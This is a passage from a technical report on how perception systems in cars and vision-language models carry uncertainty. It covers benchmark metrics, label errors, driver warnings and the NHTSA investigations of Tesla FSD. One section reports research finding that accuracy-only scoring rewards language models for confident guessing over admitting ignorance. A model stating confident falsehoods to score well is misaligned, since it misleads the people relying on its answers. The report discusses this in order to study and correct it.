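A vision-language model often works alongside other components, such as a search tool, a program that checks its answers and another language model that plans. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens to uncertainty in such systems. It describes each uncertainty signal by its form, its subject, its use, where the system records it, whose uncertainty it expresses and who acts on it. Any of these can change when the signal passes from one component to another.

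Their example is an office assistant that answers questions about purchasing rules, but the scheme also applies to the car at dusk. The figures below are invented.

| Place | Signal | What it is about | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the vision-language model | Probability of 0.62 | The answer "person by the road" | The model |
| Message to the planner | "Person possible" | The same answer | The planner |
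| Warning on the dashboard | "Poor visibility" | Driving conditions | The driver |

Each rewording loses information. "Possible" could mean 0.3 or 0.7, and the driver doesn't learn that the warning concerns a person. A message that carries only the label, like the simple tracker's, omits the uncertainty. Xia and colleagues point out that human oversight cannot restore a signal that the system lost between components.

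An uncertainty estimate can also be passed on unchanged and still be unsuitable for its new use. Semantic entropy may be good enough to choose which answers a person should review, because that only requires a reasonable ranking. But a planner that brakes at a 5% risk of collision needs a probability, and an entropy of 0.8 bits can't be compared with that threshold.

If the next component is also a language model, its own token probabilities may hide the loss. Welch and colleagues found that a conclusion already in the text makes a matching answer more predictable. A planning model that reads "the road is clear" could therefore assign a very high probability to driving on without any new evidence about the road.

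### One network or separate modules

When a system is built from separate modules, engineers can see where an error began. They can calibrate the detector, replace it without retraining everything else, and compare its boxes with the radar data. After the Tempe crash, Uber could correct the one rule that had discarded the woman's movement history.

The same crash also supports the case for joint training, because the engineers designed that rule themselves. A module passes on only the information its interface has fields for, and its developers usually train it on its own task, such as drawing accurate boxes. Joint training adjusts the whole network, including the part that processes images, to reduce errors in the final plan. The network can then learn to pass on information about a blurred shape that moves steadily but has no clear class, or to allow for errors that tend to occur together.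 However, it learns this only from the situations in its training data, and engineers can't directly check whether it has.

A compromise is to train one network jointly but have it output detected objects as well as a plan. Engineers can then inspect the objects, but these explain the plan only if the plan depends on them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that such dependence can't be assumed. In the 4-billion-parameter version of the model trained with *VL-Calibration*, replacing the written description of the image left the stated confidence almost unchanged in 82% to 90% of cases.

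Engineers could run a similar test on a driving network by deleting a pedestrian from its intermediate output and checking whether the plan changes. If the car would still brake, the plan must be using information that bypasses that output. The confidence score for the pedestrian detection would then be a poor guide to whether the car will stop for her.

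## What accuracy benchmarks measure and miss

An engineer choosing a network for a car usually starts with its published accuracy. This is measured on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images with a fixed scoring rule. The usual rules ignore how confident a network was in each answer, so two networks can have the same score even if only one of them reports lower confidence when it is wrong.

### Top-1 accuracy and mean average precision

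Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a classifier's most probable class matches the label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition.

The usual accuracy measure for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision (AP) for each class. A detector with an AP of 0.60 for pedestrians, 0.80 for cars and 0.70 for traffic cones has an mAP of 0.70. A detector with APs of 0.45, 0.85 and 0.80 has the same mAP, although it is much worse at finding pedestrians.

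Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a correct box. For 3D detection, *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains that KITTI requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap by a minimum amount, while nuScenes, another driving dataset, only requires their centres to be close enough. Under the nuScenes rule, a box of the wrong size or facing the wrong way can count as correct, so the benchmark also has a combined figure, the nuScenes Detection Score, that includes other errors. Waymo's benchmark weights average precision by heading, and *Surround-View Vision-based 3D Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes another version of the Waymo metric, for cameras, that tolerates depth errors more than sideways errors.

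None of these rules weights errors by how serious they are. Calling a van a truck lowers top-1 accuracy as much as calling a pedestrian a signpost. The rules also don't show where the errors fall. A classifier with a 5% error rate may make scattered mistakes or fail on every image with a low sun. Top-1 accuracy and mAP also use only the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score a detector gives would leave its mAP unchanged, but a planner that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 would receive almost none.

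### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason why language models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40. If it guesses, it scores about 70 but gives about 30 wrong answers.

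Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score of an answer becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. An answer that is 95% likely to be right is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. The model that guesses now scores 70 − 270 = −200, while the one that admits ignorance still scores 60.

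Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They want to change these benchmarks because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence if the main benchmarks still rewarded guessing. They accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it causes, but consider this impractical because the harm differs between applications.

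Training can create the same incentive. Rewarding language models only for right answers often makes their calibration worse, according to Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They had models state a confidence *c* with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer minus the Brier score, its expected value is

*p* − [(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

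A model gets the most from this by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. It therefore gains nothing by trading accuracy for calibration, and both improved in the experiments.

The argument carries over directly to vision-language models, which can decline to answer. It is weaker for image classifiers because they cannot decline in a top-1 test and developers usually train them with log loss, which already rewards true probabilities. Researchers might still favour overconfident designs by keeping whichever scores highest, but the newer classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested tended to be underconfident. The argument fits object detectors better, since adding low-confidence boxes cannot lower average precision and may raise it.

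In a car, failing to report an object can also cause harm, because the planner may drive into a pedestrian the detector left out. The formula still works, but with a low *t*. Under Taylor and colleagues' rule, a user who would accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss keeps every box with a probability of at least 1/11. For *t* = 1/11 the penalty is 0.1, so a false alarm counts a tenth as much as a miss. For the statement "the road is clear", *t* should be well above 0.9.

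### Selective prediction

Selective prediction tests how well a system does when it can decline to answer. The system accepts answers whose confidence reaches a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person or another sensor. Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk (the error rate among accepted answers) but also the coverage (the share of answers accepted). This coverage is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

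The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate it. Sort the *N* answers from most to least confident, let *R<sub>k</sub>* be the error rate among the first *k*, and take the average:

AURC = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *R<sub>k</sub>*

A system can lower its AURC by making fewer errors or by giving its errors lower confidence.

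### The FD-Shifts study and its correction

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, used AURC to compare methods from four research fields that all aimed to detect a classifier's failures but had different tests. Some fields used only AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. AUROC can mislead when a method changes the classifier, because extra errors that are easy to spot improve the score. For example, ConfidNet, which trains an additional part of the network to estimate confidence, had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on two datasets of small images. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on both datasets.

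The FD-Shifts benchmark covers six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. It tests each method on ordinary images and on distribution shifts such as damaged images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Across this range, no published method beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP), whether MSP was taken from a single run or averaged over 50 dropout runs. The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for single-run MSP and the Mahalanobis method, both using a vision transformer.

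| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, no shift | 86.1 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100, damaged images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| House numbers mixed with pictures of objects | 52.7 | 48.8 |

The Mahalanobis method did best only on some sets of entirely new classes, such as the one in the last row. On new classes of wildlife photographs, MSP did better, scoring 267 against 360 for Mahalanobis.

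Jaeger and colleagues also found that a rounding error could make MSP look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, many of the transformer's top probabilities rounded to exactly 1, which erased their order. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of the outputs and lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. A new method could therefore have appeared to beat the MSP baseline only because of rounding.

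Two years later, a team that included several of the same researchers showed that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). If the most confident answer is wrong, *R*<sub>1</sub> is 100%, *R*<sub>2</sub> is at least 50%, and so on. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the total number of answers, *N*, instead of by the number accepted. The area under the resulting curve (AUGRC) is the share of all images that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over the thresholds. An invented example with ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, shows the difference.

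| Ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The system with three errors is less accurate than the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10, and it is also worse at ranking its answers. It nevertheless has the better AURC. AUGRC puts the two in the right order. For a large test set, it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

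AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC on the FD-Shifts benchmark, the top three of 13 methods changed on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked one system below another that had worse accuracy and AUROC, largely because of four confident errors out of 446. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC can also magnify annotators' mistakes.

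The general finding about MSP has held up better than the individual rankings. Using both AURC and AUGRC on four datasets of small images, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple probability-based scores were best at detecting misclassified images, while the best score for unfamiliar inputs depended on the network and the type of shift. Similarly, Mucsányi and colleagues found that elaborate uncertainty methods added little on ImageNet. Some applied studies now report both AURC and AUGRC. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), for example, does so for a system that refers uncertain scans to a radiologist.

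### Scoring errors by their effect on the planner

Selective prediction takes confidence into account but usually counts every error equally. A planner-based metric weights errors by how much they change the car's plan. The evaluator runs a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output, and measures the difference between the two plans. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a version that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

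Suppose a street contains ten objects, and the planner would brake with a probability of 90% if it knew about all of them. One detector misses only the pedestrian ahead, and the probability of braking falls to 10%. Another misses only three parked cars behind the vehicle, and the probability falls to 88%. Neither raises false alarms. The first detector has the higher recall, 90% against 70%, but the KL divergence between the planner's braking probabilities with full information and with that detector's output is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76, compared with 0.002 for the second.

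In Baral's robot simulation with negatively correlated errors, the planner with the more accurate intervals had far more collisions than the one whose intervals were too wide. A test of the intervals alone would therefore give the higher rank to the planner with more collisions. The ranking by collisions partly reflects the planner's risk threshold, however, and might change with a stricter one.

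This dependence on the planner is the main weakness of the approach. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) objects that the result may vary drastically if an evaluator switches planners, or even trains the same planner on different data. A planner that reacts badly to correct detections would also make a good detector score poorly.

Evidence that planner-based metrics work better is mixed. The 2020 study found that people without special training agreed with its metric significantly more often than with existing ones. But *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared metrics with how well a simulated car drove, and found that ordinary detection scores predicted driving performance better than planner-based metrics did. The better of the two planner-based metrics, the average displacement of the planned path, had a correlation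 of 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. Metrics based on mAP had higher correlations, and the nuScenes Detection Score did better than plain mAP. The simulation used a single planner, and according to the paper, others might rely on different features of the detections. Even so, a carmaker would be unwise to replace mAP with a planner-based metric that nobody has checked against actual driving.

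### Wrong labels, reused tests and shortcuts

Benchmark scores also depend on the labels. Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 percentage points for ordinary classifiers and by 5 to 6 points for multimodal language models. The old labels had therefore made the language models look worse by comparison. Part of their gain may come from the new scoring, which accepts any valid label for an image, and from the annotators, who saw suggestions from such models while checking their work.

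Label errors are especially common in test sets that researchers build from images that models get wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images have a wrong label, and a good model is marked wrong on all of them, as well as on 95 of the other 950. A test set made from these 145 images would have wrong labels on 34% of them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test set of this kind, have a wrong label, or 44% after allowing for errors that the paper's judges missed.

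Wrong labels affect the ranking of models more on some benchmarks than on others. Penquitt and colleagues found that their new labels for four detection datasets changed the scores but left the order of the models largely the same, though the new labels still miss between 4% and 12% of the visible objects. In *RePOPE* (2025), by contrast, corrected labels strongly affected the ranking of vision-language models on a yes-or-no test of whether an object is in the picture. Many of those models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly both when the object was present and when it was absent, so a modest number of wrong labels could outweigh the differences between them.

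Reusing a test set can inflate scores even if every label is right. If a team tests 100 designs, each with a true accuracy of 85%, on 50,000 images, the best will score about 0.4 percentage points too high by chance if their errors are unrelated. The effect is smaller for related designs because they share many errors, but nearly every new vision architecture is tested on the same ImageNet images. Krumpl and colleagues found that several OOD scores do best on the original ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop them, which suggests that the scores have been tuned to that network in a similar way.

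Shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but not elsewhere, is harder to detect. Krumpl and colleagues give the example of coloured handwritten digits, where models that rely on such cues can be very accurate and still fail when the data change. A test set from the same source usually contains the same cue, so accuracy on it doesn't reveal the shortcut. In Lee and Kang's 2026 experiment with CIFAR-100, for example, classifiers that separated familiar images well from one unfamiliar dataset did much worse on another.

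### The case for benchmarks

Without a common test, each developer can choose images on which their own system does well. A shared benchmark also lets other researchers find its faults. Traub and colleagues could show what was wrong with AURC because the FD-Shifts setup let them apply a different metric to the same kinds of networks and images. The driving simulation suggests that mAP, despite what it leaves out, gives some indication of how safely a car will drive.

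Another defence of accuracy benchmarks is that accuracy comes with other good properties. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that more accurate classifiers were also better at recognising images that belong to none of their classes, across different architectures and training losses. Improving the accuracy of a simple method was enough to make it competitive with the best specialised ones.

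Recent data support this when the models differ widely. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the accuracy of 16 models on relabelled ImageNet images. They also report the share of unfamiliar images each model accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 84.9% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2% | 73.3% |
| DINOv3-7B | 90.1% | 64.4% |
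| EVA02-L | 91.5% | 65.0% |
| CLIP-B/16 (vision-language) | 73.5% | 87.0% |
| SigLIP2-g (vision-language) | 88.6% | 71.8% |

In their full results, the rank correlation between accuracy and the ability to reject unfamiliar images is about 0.8 for the eight ordinary classifiers and 0.9 for the eight vision-language models. But rejection improves much more slowly than accuracy. EVA02-L makes 44% fewer classification errors than ResNet50 but accepts only 19% fewer unfamiliar images. Higher accuracy may not cause the improvement, since the more accurate models are mostly larger and trained on more data. Li and colleagues found a nearly linear relation between accuracy and OOD detection at low and medium accuracy, but more variation above about 75% accuracy, where the choice of pretraining data mattered more.

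The relation between accuracy and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection largely disappears when the network design and training images stay the same. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found a rank correlation between the two of 0.38 among versions no more accurate than the original network, −0.08 among more accurate ones and 0.04 overall. Many of the least accurate versions had been trained to resist deliberately manipulated images. This training lowers accuracy and makes outputs less distinct, so it may partly explain the positive correlation among the less accurate versions. An engineer who replaces an old network with a much better one can reasonably expect some improvement in recognising unfamiliar inputs, but if she only changes the training method to gain a point of accuracy, she has to test for that improvement separately.

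## Warning the people who rely on the system

The driver of a car with a driver-assistance system has to take over when perception fails. In the dusk example, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h. The woman in the dark coat is 40 metres away, so a warning about her would have to come within about 0.4 seconds. If the detector misses her, it triggers no warning. The system can warn the driver minutes earlier that the camera sees poorly in this light, because that warning doesn't depend on anyone having stepped into the road.

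A warning should tell the driver that the system's perception is degraded, why, and what to do. The cause affects the response. A driver can clean a dirty lens at the next stop, but has to take over at once if the sun dazzles the camera. "Poor visibility" is a weak message because it includes neither the cause nor the response. A driver who can see the road well through a clean windscreen may also take it for a remark about the weather.

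*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes a fuller exchange for rescue drones. When a drone detects a possible victim with a confidence score of 0.43, it streams the video to an operator, who can confirm the find, reject it or request more images. In the paper's example, the score is low partly because the training data lacks snowy scenes. The proposal is mainly for tasks in which people have time to respond, as they often do when a drone is searching a riverbank but don't in a car at 50 km/h.

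### Forms of warning

The same doubt about the pedestrian can reach a driver in several forms, each of which leaves something for the driver to work out.

| Form | Example at dusk | What the driver still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Pedestrian, 62%" | Whether 62% is high enough to brake |
| Prediction set | "Pedestrian or signpost" | Which of the two is more likely |
| Words | "Possible pedestrian" | How likely "possible" is |
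| Coloured display | Amber patch on a picture of the road | What amber stands for |
| Alarm | A chime | What is wrong, and where |

A chime carries the least information but reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, while the other forms work only for someone already looking at the screen. Percentages and sets suit people with time to think, such as a radiologist or someone labelling photographs, and researchers have tested sets mostly on such tasks.

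### Trials of prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people classified images and texts with a model's help. Some saw conformal sets, which list few possible answers when the model is confident and more when it isn't. Others saw fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Since coverage was the same, the advantage must come from the varying length, which rules out more alternatives on easy cases and shows the model's uncertainty on hard ones.

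A fixed-length list is a fairly weak baseline, though. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) also compared sets with the model's single best guess, in a large online experiment. On easy images, people did no better with sets than with the simpler displays, and sometimes did worse. Sets, especially small ones, had some advantage on images unlike the training data. The coverage guarantee no longer holds on those images, so the benefit there depends on how the model happens to behave.

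People may also do worse because they overrule a good prediction set. In a study with 2,751 participants, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people who had to choose from the set performed better than people who were free to ignore it. But if a set contains the true answer 90% of the time, people who must choose from it will be wrong at least 10% of the time, however obvious the answer is to them.

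Sets can also help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell and colleagues found that calibrating separately for each group, which equalises coverage, made the benefit to human decisions more unequal than using a single threshold did. This is probably because equal coverage gives the harder group larger sets, which help people less. The researchers recommend equalising set sizes instead. That would be a poor choice for a planner that needs a guaranteed error rate at night, so the best calibration may depend on whether a person or a program receives the set.

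### Driving simulators

Drivers have less time, and the evidence on what they need comes from simulators. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, had 59 Swedish drivers supervise an automated car in snow. Drivers who saw a continuous display of the car's ability to keep driving itself took control faster when they needed to than drivers without it, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the system less, which the researchers consider a more accurate level of trust.

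*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a simpler display, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a larger margin before a collision. They also rated the system as more trustworthy, the opposite of the Swedish result. Perhaps people trust a system less when a display shows its limits constantly, and more when the warning appears only occasionally. In both studies, the drivers' behaviour is more informative than their trust ratings.

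Displaying uncertainty also has drawbacks. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, showed drivers uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while the drivers worked on a visual search task. The display led to safer takeovers, and drivers adjusted how often they looked at the road according to the level of uncertainty. But it also significantly increased their workload and interfered with the search task. If the automation is meant to free the driver's attention, a display that needs constant checking reduces that benefit.

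However well a warning is displayed, it must come early enough for people to act on it. In "Take Over!" (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either 5 or 7 seconds to take over before a hazard. Those with 5 seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Drivers who have gone months without a failure may need longer than people in a simulator, who know they are in an experiment and face a failure within the hour.

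### The Tesla visibility investigation

The best-documented dispute about such warnings concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian, in which a Tesla had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged.

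In its first set of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA asked about the driver as much as the cameras. It appeared that drivers in these crashes might not have known they were responsible for deciding where the system was suitable. NHTSA asked what triggers each warning, whether the driver sees it, and how Tesla manages the system's "conveyed confidence", meaning how capable the car appears to be.

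On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it has to complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA also describes the problem more narrowly than in 2024, when it suspected that the system did not react properly to poor visibility. It now suspects that FSD's "degradation detection system", which monitors the cameras, fails to detect when they are degraded and warn the driver.

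In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the detector therefore seem to have failed in the same conditions.

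These are the agency's observations about particular crashes. A safety defect across 3.2 million vehicles is still an allegation, and NHTSA calls it an "alleged defect" in its questions. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust, and a comparison with human drivers would require data on their crashes in the same conditions. The count may be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

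Tesla developed the monitor when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. NHTSA gives this sequence but does not claim that one event caused the other. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had received it. That does not mean it would have prevented them, and the analysis apparently gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

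### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA's next request, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for much of what an engineer would need to judge the monitor. Tesla has to state the confidence threshold that triggers each alert and whether the driver can dismiss the alert. The agency also wants the cut-off point and the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise.

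NHTSA asks several questions about timing: how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. Even a monitor that recognises every dust cloud could warn too late, because the first two delays add up. If each lasts 2 seconds, a car at 70 mph travels about 125 metres between the dust cloud coming into view and the alert, and the driver then needs time to react.

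NHTSA also asks about a 2024 Tesla update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requests Tesla's reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. There could be a good reason, since using a milder alert for mild problems can keep drivers responsive to red ones. But a driver who isn't looking at the screen can easily miss a silent yellow message. The documents do not show whether the change contributed to any of the nine crashes.

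What drivers believe about the car affects how closely they watch the road. The agency lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Musk wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes either statement has less reason to take a visibility alert seriously.

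### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's detailed defence is mostly out of public view. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), the company asked for permanent confidentiality, arguing that publishing its marked answers would help competitors improve their own vehicles and let hostile people "smear Tesla's brand". A later set of answers has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

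Tesla says publicly, in a footnote on its website, that FSD needs active supervision and does not make a car autonomous. In April 2025 the company also said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have photon-counting. Even if the claim is right, it would not let a camera see through fog or dust.

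Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on alert thresholds and false alarms. The answers on the time to alert and the change from red to yellow were still due in August. As of early December 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, with no recall or finding of a defect. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) treated it as ongoing in October.

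That article reports that on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. If so, an on-screen warning might have been useless however early it came. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has shown that poor visibility contributed.

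### Phantom braking and the cost of false alarms

Lowering the threshold can make warnings earlier, because the car reacts to weaker signs of trouble, but it can also make the car react to nothing. A second Tesla investigation, which NHTSA began in February 2022, examined reports that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braked for no visible reason while a driver-assistance system was engaged. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 reported incidents among 695,000 vehicles, after removing duplicates.

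The typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars stayed in their lanes. A car that loses 15 mph over 2 seconds falls about 7 metres behind where it would have been, and a driver following at a normal distance has room for that. NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that it had not ruled out a defect.

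Reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates in early 2022 to address the problem, though the closing document does not establish how much of the decline the updates caused. Complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity about the investigation and a recall.

Thousands of false alarms without a crash and nine crashes with missing or late warnings are not enough to show that Tesla should accept more false alarms. The false braking was harmless partly because attentive drivers corrected it and the cars behind had room. False alarms also change how people respond to later alarms. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, reviewed experiments with alerting aids and estimated that an aid with a reliability below about 70% is worse than having no aid.

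Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early alert gives drivers 8 seconds' warning of a crash but is usually a false alarm, while a late alert gives 2 seconds' warning and is nearly always justified. Drivers heed 95% of the late alerts, but only 30% of those who do have time to avoid the crash, so the late alert prevents about 29% of crashes. If everyone who heeds the early alert avoids the crash, it prevents more crashes than the late one as long as drivers heed more than 29% of early alerts. The early alert can therefore be better despite many false alarms, unless there are so many that drivers stop listening or switch it off.

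The two investigations may be connected. NHTSA noted that some patterns in the phantom-braking data coincided with Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, which also led the company to build its degradation monitor. Radar could have helped with both problems, by confirming that a shadow was not an obstacle and by detecting a car hidden by dust. One of the papers Tesla gave the agency is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has asked for everything related to it, but the paper's contents are not public.

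In July 2026 the agency also asked Tesla about the trade-off. For every FSD update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking or slowing in poor visibility, Tesla has to report whether the share of real hazards detected also changed. A drop would mean that some of the reduction came from missing more real hazards. If the share didn't fall, Tesla improved the system itself, for instance with better training images, rather than just raising a threshold.

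Designers can also reduce the number of alerts without raising the threshold for the first one. Abraham and colleagues divide a drone's reliability into three states: no intervention, possible intervention and required intervention. In a car, the middle state could trigger a quiet yellow message and the last a red one with a chime. They also add a hysteresis band, so an alert that switches on at one level of uncertainty switches off only at a clearly lower one. This keeps it from flickering when the estimate hovers around a single threshold. When several drones need help at once, the system ranks their requests, and lower-ranked drones act autonomously until the operator is free. The team had not yet built the full system when it published the proposal, so there are no figures on how many alerts this would prevent or how many victims would be found later as a result.

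## What a shared format for uncertainty needs

A driver who doesn't know what an amber patch on the screen means can still look at the road, but a planner that receives "pedestrian, 0.8" from another company's detector has only the number. It will use that number in its formulas even if the two companies mean different things by it.

### What two teams have to agree on

The teams first need to specify whether 0.8 is the probability that an object exists, that it is a pedestrian, or that the box overlaps a real pedestrian well enough. If one team reports 0.8 for "something exists" and 0.9 for "pedestrian, if it exists", the probability of a pedestrian is 0.72. Another team's 0.8 may already combine both probabilities. The class lists also have to match, because a woman pushing a bicycle may count as a pedestrian on one list and a cyclist on the other. Distance uncertainties need a shared definition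 too. If the sender means "1 metre" as a standard deviation and the receiver reads it as a 95% margin, the interval will contain the true distance only 68% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

A score of 0.8 that is right on average can be too high at dusk, as in the earlier example, so the receiver needs to know which conditions the calibration images came from. It also needs to know how many there were, since 62 correct boxes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 71%. Sending the whole test record with every box is impractical, but a message can identify the record and the software version it applies to.

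Each message also needs to include the time of measurement, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds. It needs an expiry time too. Without one, a receiver that gets no further messages about a pedestrian has no rule for when to stop using the last one.

Baral proved that separate uncertainties are not enough, so a message also needs the correlation between the errors in position and speed. Correlations between different systems are harder to supply, because a sender can't know how its errors relate to those of every possible receiver. But it can list likely causes of correlation, such as which sensors and detector produced the estimate, and whether the estimate already includes data from other cars. For example, two cars with the same detector, both facing the same low sun, will probably miss the same pedestrian.

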